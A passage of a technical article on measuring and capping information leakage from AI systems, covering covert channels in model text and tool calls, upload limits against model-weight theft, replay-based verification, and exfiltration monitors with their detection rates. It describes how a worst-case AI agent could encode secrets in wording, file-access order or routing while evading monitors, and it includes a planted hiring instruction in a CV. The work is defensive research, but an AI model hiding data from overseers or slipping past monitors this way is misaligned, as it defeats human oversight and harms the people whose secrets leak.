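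For clusters with d normally distributed features, the number of bits needed is roughly proportional to d/n, where n is now the number of examples from the cluster. For the cluster task of Brown and colleagues, it is roughly proportional to d/2²ⁿ. If d is large enough, going from one example to ten divides the number of bits by about 10 in the first case and by about 260,000 in the second. Rare cases, such as an unusual illness that appears once in the training data, need the most bits to learn from and are often the most sensitive.

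### Why a useful output can always harm someone

Even the bits a task requires can be harmful. In 1977, the statistician Tore Dalenius set the goal that access to a database should not let anyone learn something about a person that they could not learn without it. Dwork and Naor (2010) examined this goal in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* and proved that no useful release is harmless against every observer.

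Suppose a friend of the user tells an outsider, "She's busy on Tuesday at three if she got the new job, and free if she didn't." If the slot is equally likely to be free or busy, the outsider still knows only that there is a 50% chance she got the job. The outsider can then learn whether she got it from the assistant's answer of "free" or "busy", even if the assistant has no information about the job.

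Dwork and Naor turned this into a general construction for a secret of ℓ bits:

1. Take the useful answers that people will learn from the release, which nobody can guess beforehand.
2. Use a *randomness extractor*, a function that turns hard-to-guess data into nearly random bits, to compute a string of ℓ bits from those answers.
3. Combine the secret with this string by flipping each bit of the secret where the string has a 1.
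4. Give the result to the observer.

The string acts as an encryption key, so the message the observer receives looks like random noise. Once the release comes out, the observer can compute the key from the useful answers and decrypt the secret.

The proof requires the useful answers to have a min-entropy of at least 3ℓ + 2 log₂(1/ε), where ε measures how far the key is from perfectly random. For a 20-bit secret and an ε of 0.001, that is 80 bits. It also assumes that a secret of the right length almost always exists, and that without the side knowledge, even someone who sees the release can rarely find it. The observer with both the side knowledge and the release then succeeds with a probability that is higher, by

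1 − (γ + μ + ε + 2^−ℓ),

than that of anyone with the side knowledge alone. Here γ is the chance that no such secret exists, and μ is the greatest chance of finding it without the side knowledge. If γ is zero and μ is one in a million, the difference is about 99.9 percentage points. A second theorem covers releases that contain some errors, so modest noise doesn't prevent the attack, although the useful answers then need more min-entropy.

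Someone who already knows the secret has to prepare this side knowledge, and Dwork and Naor call the attacker "arguably contrived". But ordinary facts can have the same effect by accident. In their version of the Lithuanian height example, the ordinary fact is that someone is two inches shorter than the average woman.

The count bound still applies to an observer with side knowledge, provided the starting chance takes that knowledge into account. With a cap of 5 bits, an observer who holds an encrypted 20-bit code can raise their chance of guessing the code from about one in a million to at most 32 in a million. Dwork and Naor rule out a guarantee of no harm, but a task that needs few bits allows a cap that keeps the possible harm small.

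### When useful and secret information can be separated

Some privacy papers claim that a system cannot be more useful than it is leaky. For example, Noorbakhsh, Khalili and Schatbakhsh (2026), in *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks*, write that "utility cannot exceed privacy leakage". They studied a language model split between a user's device and a cloud server. The device runs the first few layers on the prompt and sends the intermediate results to the server, which computes the next word. The device computes those results from the prompt alone, so they cannot contain more information about the next word than about the prompt.

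That inequality is correct, but it counts everything in the prompt as secret. Suppose an assistant has 1,000 bits of hotel availability and an unrelated 128-bit encryption key. It can report all the availability, which gives 1,000 bits of usefulness, and leak nothing about the key. Noorbakhsh and colleagues draw a similar distinction when they measure how well sensitive words, such as medical terms, can be recovered separately from common words.

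In most tasks the useful data and the secret are related. Let S be the secret, X the useful data and Y the output, and suppose the system computes Y from X alone. What Y reveals about X consists of what it reveals about S plus what it would add for someone who already knew S. The second part cannot exceed H(X|S), so

leakage about S ≥ usefulness − H(X|S),

where usefulness is I(X;Y). Leakage is therefore unavoidable only when the usefulness exceeds the uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows the secret.

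In *From the Information Bottleneck to the Privacy Funnel*, Makhdoumi, Salamatian and colleagues (2014) turned the search for the best output into an optimization problem. Their *privacy funnel* is the smallest possible leakage I(S;Y) for a required usefulness I(X;Y) ≥ R. The older *information bottleneck* instead keeps as much information about S as possible while compressing X. Asoodeh and Calmon (2020) explain in *Bottleneck Problems* that the two are the lower and upper edges of the region of all achievable combinations of usefulness and leakage. Along the lower edge, leakage can stay at zero as usefulness increases, up to some point, and then rise.

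For example, suppose a colleague wants to know when the user's appointment is. The appointment is equally likely to be in the morning, at midday or in the evening, and the chance that it is medical is 20%, 50% or 80% respectively. The assistant can safely say whether the appointment is at midday, because the chance that it is medical is 50% either way (the morning and evening cases average to 50%). The colleague learns 0.92 of the 1.58 bits about the time and nothing about whether the appointment is medical. Naming the exact time would leak 0.19 bits about whether it is medical.

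This works because the odds for midday are a mixture of the odds for morning and evening. In general, each value of the useful data gives a list of probabilities, one for each value of the secret. *On Perfect Privacy* (2017) shows that some useful output with zero leakage exists if and only if these lists are *linearly dependent*, meaning that some list equals a weighted sum of the others, with negative weights allowed. *Principal Inertia Components and Applications* (2017) notes that such an output always exists when the useful data can take more values than the secret.

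If the appointment can only be in the morning or in the evening, the lists are independent, and any reply that reveals anything about the time also reveals something about the secret. Naming the time then gives the colleague 1 bit and leaks 0.28 bits, so leakage is still much smaller than usefulness. Where zero leakage is impossible, a system can also reveal a little useful information by allowing a small leak, using methods like those in *Data Disclosure with Non-zero Leakage and Non-invertible Leakage Matrix* (2021).

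For larger problems, Makhdoumi and colleagues propose an algorithm that starts by revealing X in full. At each step it merges the two outputs whose merger reduces leakage the most, as long as the result stays useful enough. In the example it would start with three replies and could merge "morning" and "evening" into "not midday". The algorithm may miss the best solution, because choosing the best merger at each step does not always lead to it.

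The funnel also measures leakage by mutual information, which can understate the danger to a particular person. Makhdoumi and colleagues defend this choice with a theorem that limits how much any observer gains from the output. If the observer's losses from wrong beliefs never exceed L, the output reduces the average loss by at most 2√2 × L × √I(S;Y), where I(S;Y) is the leakage in natural units (1 bit is about 0.69 of them). Because of the square root, a leakage of only 0.01 units still allows a reduction of up to 28% of L. Asoodeh and Calmon recommend replacing mutual information with measures based directly on an observer's chance of guessing correctly.

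These results assume that the system follows the designer's rule. A worst-case assistant that can read the type of appointment could say "midday" for medical appointments and "not midday" for all others, so a reply that looks safe would leak a full bit about the secret. The designer can prevent this by hiding the type of appointment from the assistant. If a separate program gives a language model only the words "midday" or "not midday", and the model has no other source of information about the appointment, it can write the colleague ten pages without revealing anything about whether the appointment is medical.

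## Comparing the room in a rich output with the size of the secret

A report on confidential bids needs only 3 bits to recommend one of eight suppliers, but ten pages of wording could hold many thousands of bits. Whether that extra room is dangerous depends on the size of the secret. A one-page message could hold an encryption key many times over, but the weights of a large language model (the numbers that define it) would fill more than a billion such messages.

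### Splitting the entropy of an output

The formula from the Shannon proof of the count bound, rearranged, splits the entropy of an output into two parts:

H(Y) = I(S;Y) + H(Y|S).

I(S;Y) is the leakage. H(Y|S) is the rest of the output's entropy, the variation that even someone who knew the secret could not predict, such as the choice of greeting.

Suppose the calendar assistant answers "free" or "busy", each half the time, in one of twelve wordings picked at random. Of the reply's 4.58 bits of entropy, one concerns the slot and the other 3.58 are noise. Now suppose the assistant can also read the user's four-digit PIN. A worst-case assistant that shares a code with the outsider can choose the wording according to the PIN, so that each reply narrows the 10,000 possible PINs to about 833. Across many users, every wording still comes up about as often as before, so the entropy is still about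 4.58 bits, but all of it is now leakage.

Such signals fit in the reply's *spare capacity*, the freedom left once the reply meets the task's requirements. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, give an upper limit on what an attacker can hide there. A hidden message that the recipient must always be able to read can't contain more bits than the entropy of the outputs that carry it, rounded up.

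A theorem by Hopper, Langford and von Ahn shows how close to this limit an attacker can get. For any practical test for hidden messages, some method hides almost as many bits as the min-entropy of honest outputs, and the test flags its messages hardly more often than honest ones. The theorem relies on a standard cryptographic assumption, and the hiding method may need an impractical amount of computation. Still, a designer can't assume that a good enough detector will make the spare capacity harmless.

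The entropy of honest outputs estimates only how much information an agent can hide while its outputs look normal. If they don't need to look normal, the only limit is the number of possible outputs.

### Three estimates for text

With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, each token can carry at most log₂ 200,000, or about 17.6 bits, so a 300-token message can carry at most about 5,300 bits. A message would have to consist of random tokens to reach this limit, and any reader would notice that.

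Compression gives an estimate of the entropy of text that reads normally. A language model predicts each token from the ones before it, and *arithmetic coding* then uses few bits for tokens the model rated likely and many for those it rated unlikely. The average compressed length can't be lower than the entropy of the text, so it gives an upper estimate.

Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, compressed a large collection of real conversations with chatbots. Using a general model with 7 billion parameters, they reduced the conversations to 18% of the vocabulary ceiling, or about 3 bits per token. After they trained small add-ons for particular topics, the figure fell to 9%, or about 1.5 bits. For conversations about code, it fell from 28% to 10%. The text was the same each time, so much of the apparent free choice measured with the general model was predictable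 by a model trained on the topic.

A filter can enforce a cap by limiting the compressed length of each message. But an average 300-token message needs roughly 900 bits with the general model, so the limit would have to be higher than 900 bits to avoid blocking many honest messages.

The limit also depends on whose writing counts as normal. *The Statistical Signature of LLMs* (2026) reports that texts by language models compress better than texts by people. The models' texts also become more compressible with length, unlike human texts. A filter that accepts anything a person might write therefore leaves more spare capacity than one tuned to a particular model.

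Asking a model for shorter answers removes less spare capacity than the drop in length suggests. When Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues had a model rewrite its solutions to competition mathematics problems as briefly as possible, the text shrank to about a quarter of its length, but its compressed size only halved. Most of the text it cut was predictable phrases such as "Step 1", which carried little information.

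Someone who knows the exact prompt and model can predict the text better still. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) measures how many choices a model effectively has at each step, called the *branching factor*. It is 2 raised to the average entropy per token in bits, so a branching factor of 2 means one bit per token. On science and mathematics questions, six models had branching factors between 1.23 and 1.35, or roughly 0.3 to 0.4 bits per token. For short stories, one series of models had a branching factor of 4.05 before training to follow instructions and 2.17 afterwards, or about 2 and 1.1 bits per token.

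| What the estimate assumes | Bits per token | Bits in 300 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any token from a vocabulary of 200,000 | 17.6 | 5,283 |
| Normal chatbot text, general compressor | about 3 | about 900 |
| Normal chatbot text, compressor trained on the topic | about 1.5 | about 450 |
| Story, known prompt and model | 1.1 | 335 |
| Answer to a science question, known prompt and model | 0.3 to 0.4 | 90 to 130 |

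These figures come from different models and kinds of text, so they show only orders of magnitude. The branching factors are also underestimates, because Yang and colleagues excluded the least likely tokens when they generated text. None of the averages is an upper limit, as Smith's divisible-by-8 program showed.

Even at the low end of the table, with an assumed half a bit per token, a 300-token message has 150 bits of spare capacity, which is more than enough to hold a 128-bit encryption key.

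### A coding task and its tool calls

The same comparison works for code and actions. Suppose a company keeps a random 128-bit key in a settings file, and someone asks a coding agent to write a function that finds the first free half-hour in a calendar. The correct function doesn't depend on the key, so the task requires zero bits of information about it. The observer is an outside hosting company that can read the finished code and see which files the agent opens.

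In the experiments of Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5's answers to short Python problems averaged 164 tokens. With their vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, an answer of that length can carry at most 2,724 bits. If it compresses as well as the conversations about code did, that falls to between 272 and 763 bits. Tests can check what the function computes, but the agent can still choose the names, the comments and often the order of the steps.

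Before writing, the agent opens six of the project's 200 files. It can choose and order six files in about 2⁴⁶ ways. If exactly six files are relevant, an agent that wants to look normal has to open those, but it can still open them in 720 different orders, which is 9.5 bits. Suppose it can also run the tests up to 16 times, but more than four runs would look odd.

| Part of the output | Ceiling in bits | Bits if the agent must look normal |
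| --- | --- | --- |
| 164 tokens of code | 2,724 | 272 to 763 |
| Six files opened, and their order | 46 | 9.5 |
| Number of test runs | 4 | 2 |
| *Total* | *2,774* | *about 280 to 770* |

The code alone has room for at least two copies of the key. The actions have much less room, but each task adds more. At 11.5 bits per task, the actions in twelve tasks have enough room for the key, even if a person rewrites every line of code before the hosting company sees it.

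An observer who knew the prompt and the model could narrow this estimate further. If the code were as predictable as the answers to science questions, 50 to 70 bits would remain, which is too few for a 128-bit key. If it were only as predictable as a short story, about 180 bits would remain, which is enough. This suggests that a single short function is a borderline case. A 5,000-token change has more than enough room for the key, since about 8,300 bits would remain even with the compressor trained on code.

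Tool calls may be less predictable than these text figures suggest. Yang and colleagues found that a model's branching factor usually falls as it writes, because its earlier words constrain the later ones, but rises again when it receives something unexpected. In one test, they gave models a task, a partial plan and a message about what had just happened. The branching factor at the next step was higher after messages that upset the plan than after messages that everything was going as expected, although the difference was smaller for models with heavier training to follow instructions. A coding agent gets such surprises whenever a test fails or a file is missing. An outsider who controls some of what the agent reads might cause them deliberately to raise its branching factor.

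### Secrets from 13 bits to 8 trillion

The size of secrets varies far more than the capacity of messages. The table assumes a PIN with all 10,000 values equally likely and a database with 100 bytes of unpredictable data about each of 100,000 customers. The last two columns show how much text an agent would need in order to send the whole secret.

| Secret | Size in bits | At the ceiling of 17.6 bits per token | At half a bit per token |
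| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four-digit PIN | 13.3 | 1 token | 27 tokens |
| Encryption key | 128 | 8 tokens | 256 tokens |
| Customer database | 80 million | about 15,000 messages of 300 tokens | about 530,000 messages |
| Model weights of 1 TB | 8 trillion | 1.5 billion messages | 53 billion messages |

Free text is unsafe for both the PIN and the key under any realistic estimate of its spare capacity. Even a short paragraph has room for the PIN. To protect them, the designer would have to take away most of the agent's choices, for instance by replacing free text with a menu.

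The database is an intermediate case. An assistant that writes 100 messages a day would need about five months to send it at the ceiling and over 14 years at half a bit per token. Whether the cap protects it depends on how many messages the agent sends and how long the data stays sensitive.

The cap can allow users a very large amount of output and still protect the weights. The weights have therefore become the main practical case for limiting the total amount of data that leaves a system.

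### Upload limits for model weights

Ryan Greenblatt worked out such a limit in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a 2024 paper from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Exfiltration means secretly copying data out of a system. A developer would limit the total data that its servers can upload while they run the model. If the limit over the model's lifetime is smaller than the weights, even attackers who fully control the servers can't upload a complete copy.

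The limit is practical only if the model's legitimate output is also small compared with its weights. Greenblatt expected this to hold, at least roughly, for a developer's best model. A well-known rule for compute-efficient training is to use about 20 tokens per parameter. If customers wanted the model to generate vastly more tokens than that, the developer probably should have spent more on training. He therefore guessed that the total output would be at most ten or a hundred times the number of training tokens, and might be smaller than that number. The argument is weaker for cheaper models, which developers train to generate far more text relative to their size.

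Only text that customers will read has to leave the data centre. Their prompts came from outside, and the model's private reasoning and rejected drafts can stay inside. The developer can also compress the text. In Greenblatt's design, a secure inner data centre runs the strong model and sends out each reply in compressed form. An outer data centre reconstructs the reply using a weaker model that the developer could accept losing, so tokens that the weaker model predicts well take almost no bits to send.

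He illustrated this with a hypothetical GPT-6 that has 100 TB of weights and writes a 100,000-token book for each of 8 billion people. How much data leaves the data centre depends on the compression.

| Bits per token | Total upload | Compared with the weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 17.6 (vocabulary ceiling) | 1,760 TB | 17.6 times as much |
| 1.5 (compressor trained on the topic) | 150 TB | 1.5 times as much |
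| 1 | 100 TB | the same |
| 0.1 (Greenblatt's optimistic case) | 10 TB | one tenth |

In a small experiment by his colleague Fabien Roger, a weaker model trained to imitate a stronger one compressed the stronger model's answers to less than 1 bit per token. Redwood Research considered 0.1 bits per token unlikely without further measures, such as training the strong model to write text that the weak one can predict. At the measured compression rate, the upload for all those books would be close to the size of the weights, which leaves little margin.

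Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues point out that the compression also requires both ends to calculate identical probabilities, because a tiny mismatch can make the rest of a message unreadable. Such mismatches are common because different machines often round numbers differently.

An upload limit above the size of the weights can still be useful, because attackers would have to take over a large share of traffic for a long time, and customers might notice odd replies. But attackers can compress the weights before sending them, and someone who controls the servers can misuse the model without copying it. Greenblatt estimated a 25% chance that upload limits could cheaply rule out theft of the weights unless the thieves defeat the building's physical security. He thought it about 60% likely that the limits would be a useful line of defence even without a strong guarantee.

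Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had introduced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which restrict how quickly data can leave the systems that hold its model weights. It presented these controls as the most specific to protecting weights among more than 100 security measures. In its report on the measures, Anthropic also listed a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights, and acknowledged that its first implementation would almost certainly not be perfect.

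### Checking replies by running the model again

A developer can tightly limit most other traffic but must still send customers their replies. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues consider a 1 TB model whose servers send out 1,000 GB per day. Attackers who could use all of that traffic would extract the weights in about a day.

Their defence reduces the spare capacity of the replies. A language model chooses each token using random numbers computed from a starting value, the *seed*. A second run with the same prompt, model and seed should produce the same text, which would leave an attacker no choices. But rounding differences between machines change some tokens, and in their experiments about 2% of positions had more than one plausible token.

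The system works as follows:

1. A separate server logs every prompt, reply and seed.
2. An isolated machine with a trusted copy of the model checks a random sample of the replies. It can process a whole reply in one pass, which takes much less work than writing it.
3. For each token, it estimates how likely an honest server would have been to produce that token with that seed.
4. Security staff investigate if too many tokens are implausible.

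This limits the leak at each position according to how many tokens the checker would accept there. If it would accept three, an attacker who wants to avoid detection can send at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. In most positions it accepts only one token, so the attacker can send nothing. The limit for the whole reply is the sum of the limits for each position.

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues tested this on replies to 500 prompts by each of four models. For the largest, with 30 billion parameters, they report that less than 0.5% of the traffic could carry stolen data, which would slow theft by a factor of more than 200. Stealing the 1 TB model would then take over 200 days instead of one. Elsewhere they claim a reduction of at least 100 times. They also give the false alarm rate as 0.01 in one place and 0.01% in another, so the exact trade-off is uncertain.

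A slowdown of this size could make stolen weights obsolete before the thief has all of them, but it protects a key much less. Half a percent of the vocabulary ceiling is about 0.09 bits per token, or 26 bits in a 300-token message, so five messages could carry a 128-bit key. The researchers derive a lower figure of slightly over 0.02 bits per token, or about 6 bits per message, when the recipient doesn't know the seed and the attacker can't search through many possible replies. They describe the model behind this figure as very simplified.

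The scheme also works only if the checking machine and the logs are secure, attackers cannot predict which replies the machine will check, and they have no other way to get the secret out, such as the timing of messages.

Above all, the scheme assumes that the model does not leak data as part of its normal behaviour, and Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues explicitly exclude models that do. Replaying the model protects against someone who tampers with its output, but not against a worst-case model. If the calendar assistant's wording depends on a PIN in its prompt, a trusted copy with the same prompt and seed will produce the same wording, so every token will match and the PIN will still leak.

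### Patient attackers

An attacker who tampers with replies can still keep mismatches within the normal rate and spread the theft over many replies. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (October 2026) tested a monitor designed to catch this by combining weak evidence from many replies.

Between 41% and 87% of honest replies in their experiments contained at least one mismatch, so counting such replies would reveal little. They therefore also measured the size of the correct token's lead. Honest mismatches are common when that lead is very small but very rare when it is large. Their monitor averages seven scores, each with a different minimum lead. Each score starts at 1 and can rise after a reply with a mismatch above its minimum lead, or fall after a reply without one.

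The monitor sets these changes so that, on average, honest traffic never increases a score. A theorem Jean Ville proved in 1939 then guarantees that the average score has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching 200, however long the monitor runs. The total chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, allowing for errors in the initial measurement of honest traffic. This holds only while the prompts, model and machines stay similar to those in the initial measurement.

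Attackers who didn't know the seed and tried to send 0.10 to 0.18 bits per token triggered the alarm every time, typically after 6 to 14 replies. Attackers who knew the seed could make their changes look much more like honest mismatches. The table shows how often the monitor caught them within 250 replies at three rates.

| Model | Hidden bits per token | Caught within 250 replies |
| --- | --- | --- |
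| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.007 / 0.018 / 0.036 | 0% / 46% / 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.010 / 0.026 / 0.047 | 6% / 100% / 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.010 / 0.024 / 0.046 | 0% / 0% / 2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.007 / 0.017 / 0.030 | 0% / 0% / 0% |

The monitor did worst on the last two models, whose honest mismatches were more frequent and more often large. Both models send each token through only part of the network, a design in which a small rounding difference may have larger effects. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested only four models, so they could not establish that this design was the cause.

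They also tried the 2025 rule for classifying single tokens, raising an alarm at the first token classified as dangerous. This flagged nearly every stream of honest replies and none of the attacks without the seed. The comparison is somewhat harsh on the 2025 paper, which left open when to raise an alarm, but it shows that a limit on accepted tokens doesn't by itself provide a usable alarm.

For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the 250 replies contained about 70,000 tokens. At 0.030 bits per token, an attacker could have sent about 2,100 bits undetected, enough for sixteen 128-bit keys. At the same rate, sending 1 TB of weights would require about 260 trillion tokens. A company sending 250 billion tokens a day, roughly a terabyte of text, would take almost three years to produce that many, even if the attacker could use every reply.

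An attack that long would also give the monitor billions of replies to examine instead of 250. The extra replies help only if the attack produces more mismatches than the monitor allows for in honest traffic. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues conclude that such low rates may slow the theft of weights enough but do not prevent the theft of small secrets.

### What a short message is worth

Moskowitz and Kang, who studied covert channels, raised a more general version of this problem in the 1990s. Capacity measures how much information a channel can carry, but not how important a short message is. One bit is enough to reveal whether a patient has cancer or whether a company will accept a takeover offer.

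The objection is strongest when capacity means a long-run rate. The assistant that may replace one of a million standard acknowledgements has a rate of only about 0.00002 bits per message, yet it can convey a six-digit code. A limit on the total, such as 3 bits over the lifetime of the code, avoids this mistake. But it still treats all bits alike, and protecting a yes/no fact requires a cap below one bit, which free text can't meet.

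The reply to Moskowitz and Kang is that a cap can protect against bulk loss even when it can't protect any particular small fact. Suppose an agent has access to a database of 100,000 customer records, each 800 bits long, and may send out no more than 10,000 bits a day. In the worst case, it can reveal at most twelve complete records a day, and would need almost 22 years to reveal them all. Without the cap, it could send the entire database in one large file. The cap may therefore turn a disaster for the company into a contained incident, but it doesn't reduce the harm to the twelve customers whose records leak on the first day.

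## Measuring usefulness and leakage together in working agents

The count bound is the most a system could leak if it used every choice it has. To measure what it does leak, someone has to run it, show the outputs to a guesser and check how much of the secret the guesser recovers. A better guesser or attacker might recover more, so, apart from sampling error, the true worst case lies between the measured figure and the count bound.

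Measured leakage can be far below the count bound. Suppose an assistant that knows a secret code writes 300-token messages, and reveals the code only when a request contains one particular six-digit number. Testers send 10,000 requests, each with a different six-digit number. They have a 1% chance of including the right one, so they will probably measure no leakage, while the count bound is about 5,300 bits. By a standard statistical rule, 10,000 random tests without a leak give 95% confidence that the leak rate is below 0.03%. But that rate applies only to requests like the ones tested, and an attacker who knows the number needs just one request.

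Real defences can fail in the same way. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) examined a personal assistant whose instructions told it to check identity and consent before sharing anything. It leaked 1.9% to 3.0% of private items under the attacks the defence's designers had found, and 43.8% to 75.6% under three new ones. When the researchers moved enforcement into a program outside the model, leakage was between 0% and 3.3% in all their tests. Usefulness on ordinary tasks was 72.4%, compared with 75.9% for the best of the other defences. The new leakage figures are also lower estimates, because untested attacks could leak more.

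### Hints and negotiations

In *SNEAK*, Avsian and Heck (2026) tested whether language models can write a hint that helps an insider but not an outsider. The model sees 10 to 12 words from one category, learns which of them is the secret, and writes a message of up to five words. An ally who knows the secret has to pick out this message from among five decoys that a program generated without access to the secret. An outsider who sees only the list and the message has to guess the word. If the secret is "hat", then "rabbit" works well, because someone who already has a hat in mind will think of a magician.

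Three other language models played the ally and the outsider. Usefulness depends on the probability that the ally gives to the right message, and leakage on the probability p that the outsider gives to the right word. With W words on the list,

leakage = (p − 1/W) / (1 − 1/W),

so a random guess scores 0% and certainty scores 100%. Usefulness uses the same formula with the number of messages, and negative scores count as zero.

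| Source of the hint | Usefulness | Leakage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 91% | 34% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 92% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 99% | 75% |
| GPT-5.4 | 63% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15% | 12% |
| Synonym for the secret | 76% | 71% |
| Synonym for the category | 31% | 8% |

On a list of 12 words, 34% leakage means the outsider gives the secret a probability of about 39%, as if the hint had narrowed the list to two or three words. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the probability is about 77%. These are gains of roughly 2.2 and 3.2 bits over a blind guess, out of a possible 3.6.

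The comparison somewhat favors the people. Three people wrote a hint for each of 117 secrets, and Avsian and Heck counted only the best of the three, while each model had one try at each of 1,394 secrets. The instructions also differed, which may explain some of the gap. The models were asked to "strongly hint" at the word and to think about what set it apart from the others, while the people were warned against naming the most distinctive feature if that made the secret easy to guess.

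Extra effort by the models mostly either lowered both leakage and usefulness or raised both. When Gemma-3-27B wrote a hint and then a hint for its own hint, leakage fell from 59% to 26%, but usefulness also fell, from 92% to 63%. When GPT-5.4 reasoned before answering, its usefulness rose from 63% to 84%, but its leakage also rose, from 50% to 68%.

*Loyal Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a different pattern in agents that bargain, pursue complaints or make applications for a user. The agent knows private facts, such as the most its user would pay in rent. A second model plays the other party, reads the agent's reply and lists the private facts it can infer. A third model judges how much of each fact the list recovers. Leakage is the share of facts recovered, with more damaging facts counting up to three times as much. The judge also scores usefulness, which is progress towards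 the user's goal without giving ground.

The researchers trained three small models with a reward equal to usefulness minus half the leakage. (The training also covered resistance to manipulation.)

| Model | Usefulness before and after | Leakage before and after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 52%, 60% | 58%, 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58%, 63% | 37%, 6% |
| Marin-8B | 51%, 62% | 57%, 13% |

For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 had 66% usefulness and 11% leakage without this training, and GPT-5.5 had 65% and 19%.

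Qwen3-4B's average reply shrank from 113 words to 92 during training, and fewer than 2% of replies avoided leakage by being unhelpful, so the trained models had not simply stopped answering. When they still leaked, it was typically because they added a supporting fact that nobody had asked for.

Usefulness and leakage had almost no linear correlation among individual replies from the trained models (−0.16 for Marin-8B, 0.02 for Llama-3.1-8B and −0.15 for Qwen3-4B). Of Marin-8B's 1,007 most useful replies, 72.7% had no measured leakage, but five revealed every protected fact.

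These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. The usefulness score falls when the other party exploits what it has learned, so it partly depends on leakage by construction. The trained models also leak little in most replies, so there is little variation in leakage to correlate with usefulness. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rank correlation between replies' usefulness and leakage was 0.46. Huang and colleagues discount this figure because 87.3% of that model's most useful replies tie at zero leakage.

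Neither experiment measures capacity in bits. The hint game measures how well an outsider can guess one word from a short list. The negotiation score counts facts, and a fact such as a rent budget might have ten plausible values or ten thousand. In both, the guesser reads the message as ordinary language, so it would miss a budget that an agent had encoded in the word order.

The negotiation guesser also missed leaks in plain language. Huang and colleagues ran it at four randomness settings on the same replies from a partly trained Qwen3-4B. Each run recovered between 432 and 477 facts, but together the four recovered 601, so every run missed at least a fifth of the combined total. A fifth run might have recovered more.

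### How leakage affects the number of attempts

An attacker who can send many queries does not need much leakage from each. *Bits Leaked per Query* predicts that the number of queries an attack needs is

N ≈ log₂(1/ε) / I,

where ε is the chance of failure the attacker will accept and I is the leakage per query. In its experiments, attackers who adapted their queries to earlier replies followed this pattern closely. Doubling the leakage roughly halved the number of queries. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the slopes for the seven models were between −0.97 and −1.03, where the formula predicts −1. Attackers who did not adapt gained little from extra leakage, with slopes between −0.32 and 0.26.

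Leakage here means Shannon leakage about the attack's target, such as whether the attack succeeds. In theory, the estimation methods can only understate it.

An attacker can succeed with fewer queries than the formula gives, although the paper presents that number as a minimum no attacker can beat. Suppose the target is a yes/no fact with even odds, and the reply states it plainly. One query leaks 1 bit and settles the question, whereas the formula gives a minimum of ten queries for a failure rate of one in a thousand. The inverse law is better treated as an observed pattern.

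A second formula in the paper, based on Fano's inequality, is sound for K equally likely secrets:

N ≥ ((1 − ε) log₂ K − 1) / I.

At half a bit per query, an attacker who wants a 99% chance of finding a random 128-bit key needs at least 252 queries. This result holds only if I, the figure used for leakage per query, is a true upper limit for every query, which a measured estimate is not. The formula also shares the weakness of other limits on average leakage.

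### Auditing an agent without seeing its secrets

In these experiments the testers know the secret, so they can check the guesses. A monitor that watches an agent's outgoing messages usually can't make this check, because it has no access to the private record behind each message. Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages*, asked what such a monitor could establish even if it were given the exact distribution of the messages and how an honest agent would behave.

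Even when a monitor sees how often an agent sends each message, the leakage can provably lie anywhere within a range. Suppose a private yes/no fact has even odds, and an agent sends one standard message two thirds of the time and another one third of the time. The monitor sees the same proportions whether or not the messages depend on the fact, but leakage is zero if the choice of message has nothing to do with the fact and 0.459 bits if the agent sends the rarer message only when the fact is true.

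An agent can complete every task correctly, keep the expected mix of messages and still reveal a full private bit, so checking its work isn't enough to determine the total leakage. According to the proof, the monitor can determine the total only if the information the task needs also fixes either the honest message, which leaves the honest agent no choice of wording, or the rest of the private record, which leaves nothing more to leak.

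To test this in practice, the researchers had a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, read synthetic incident reports and write messages routing each report to one of 16 destinations. They let an irrelevant private bit influence which wording the model sent. The recipient could recover the bit in all 8,192 test rounds, and routing accuracy was 98.60%, compared with 98.90% without the leak. Monitors that looked for generally unusual text detected the leak no better than chance.

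Restricting the messages worked much better than watching them. A program read the destination from each message and replaced the text with a standard form. This left every routing decision unchanged, and the sender could signal only by choosing a wrong destination. Pandey and colleagues proved that the leakage is then at most twice the share of misrouted incidents, or 0.028 bits in their test. The bound holds even if the sender and recipient share a secret code, but it requires that the private bit be equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever the correct destination.

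An auditor with access to the model itself can try something else. Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026), in *GIF*, measure how strongly a passage in the prompt influences the model's next token. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers. Their method considers small random changes to the numbers for one passage, keeps everything else fixed, and asks how much the next token would reveal about those changes. An exact answer is impractical to compute, so they replace the model with a simpler system that has normally distributed noise. Its leakage in bits is

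½ Σ log₂(1 + τλᵢ),

where τ sets the size of the changes and each λᵢ measures how much a change in one direction shifts the probabilities of the next token. In one example, an applicant's CV contains an instruction to recommend the applicant whatever the hiring criteria. That instruction scored 82 bits, the real criteria 27 and the remaining text 16.

The researchers proved that this score is at least as large as the information about the changes, apart from an error that becomes negligible relative to τ as τ shrinks. The proof assumes that the model responds almost linearly to small changes around the prompt. Software checked the mathematics, but not whether any particular model meets that assumption.

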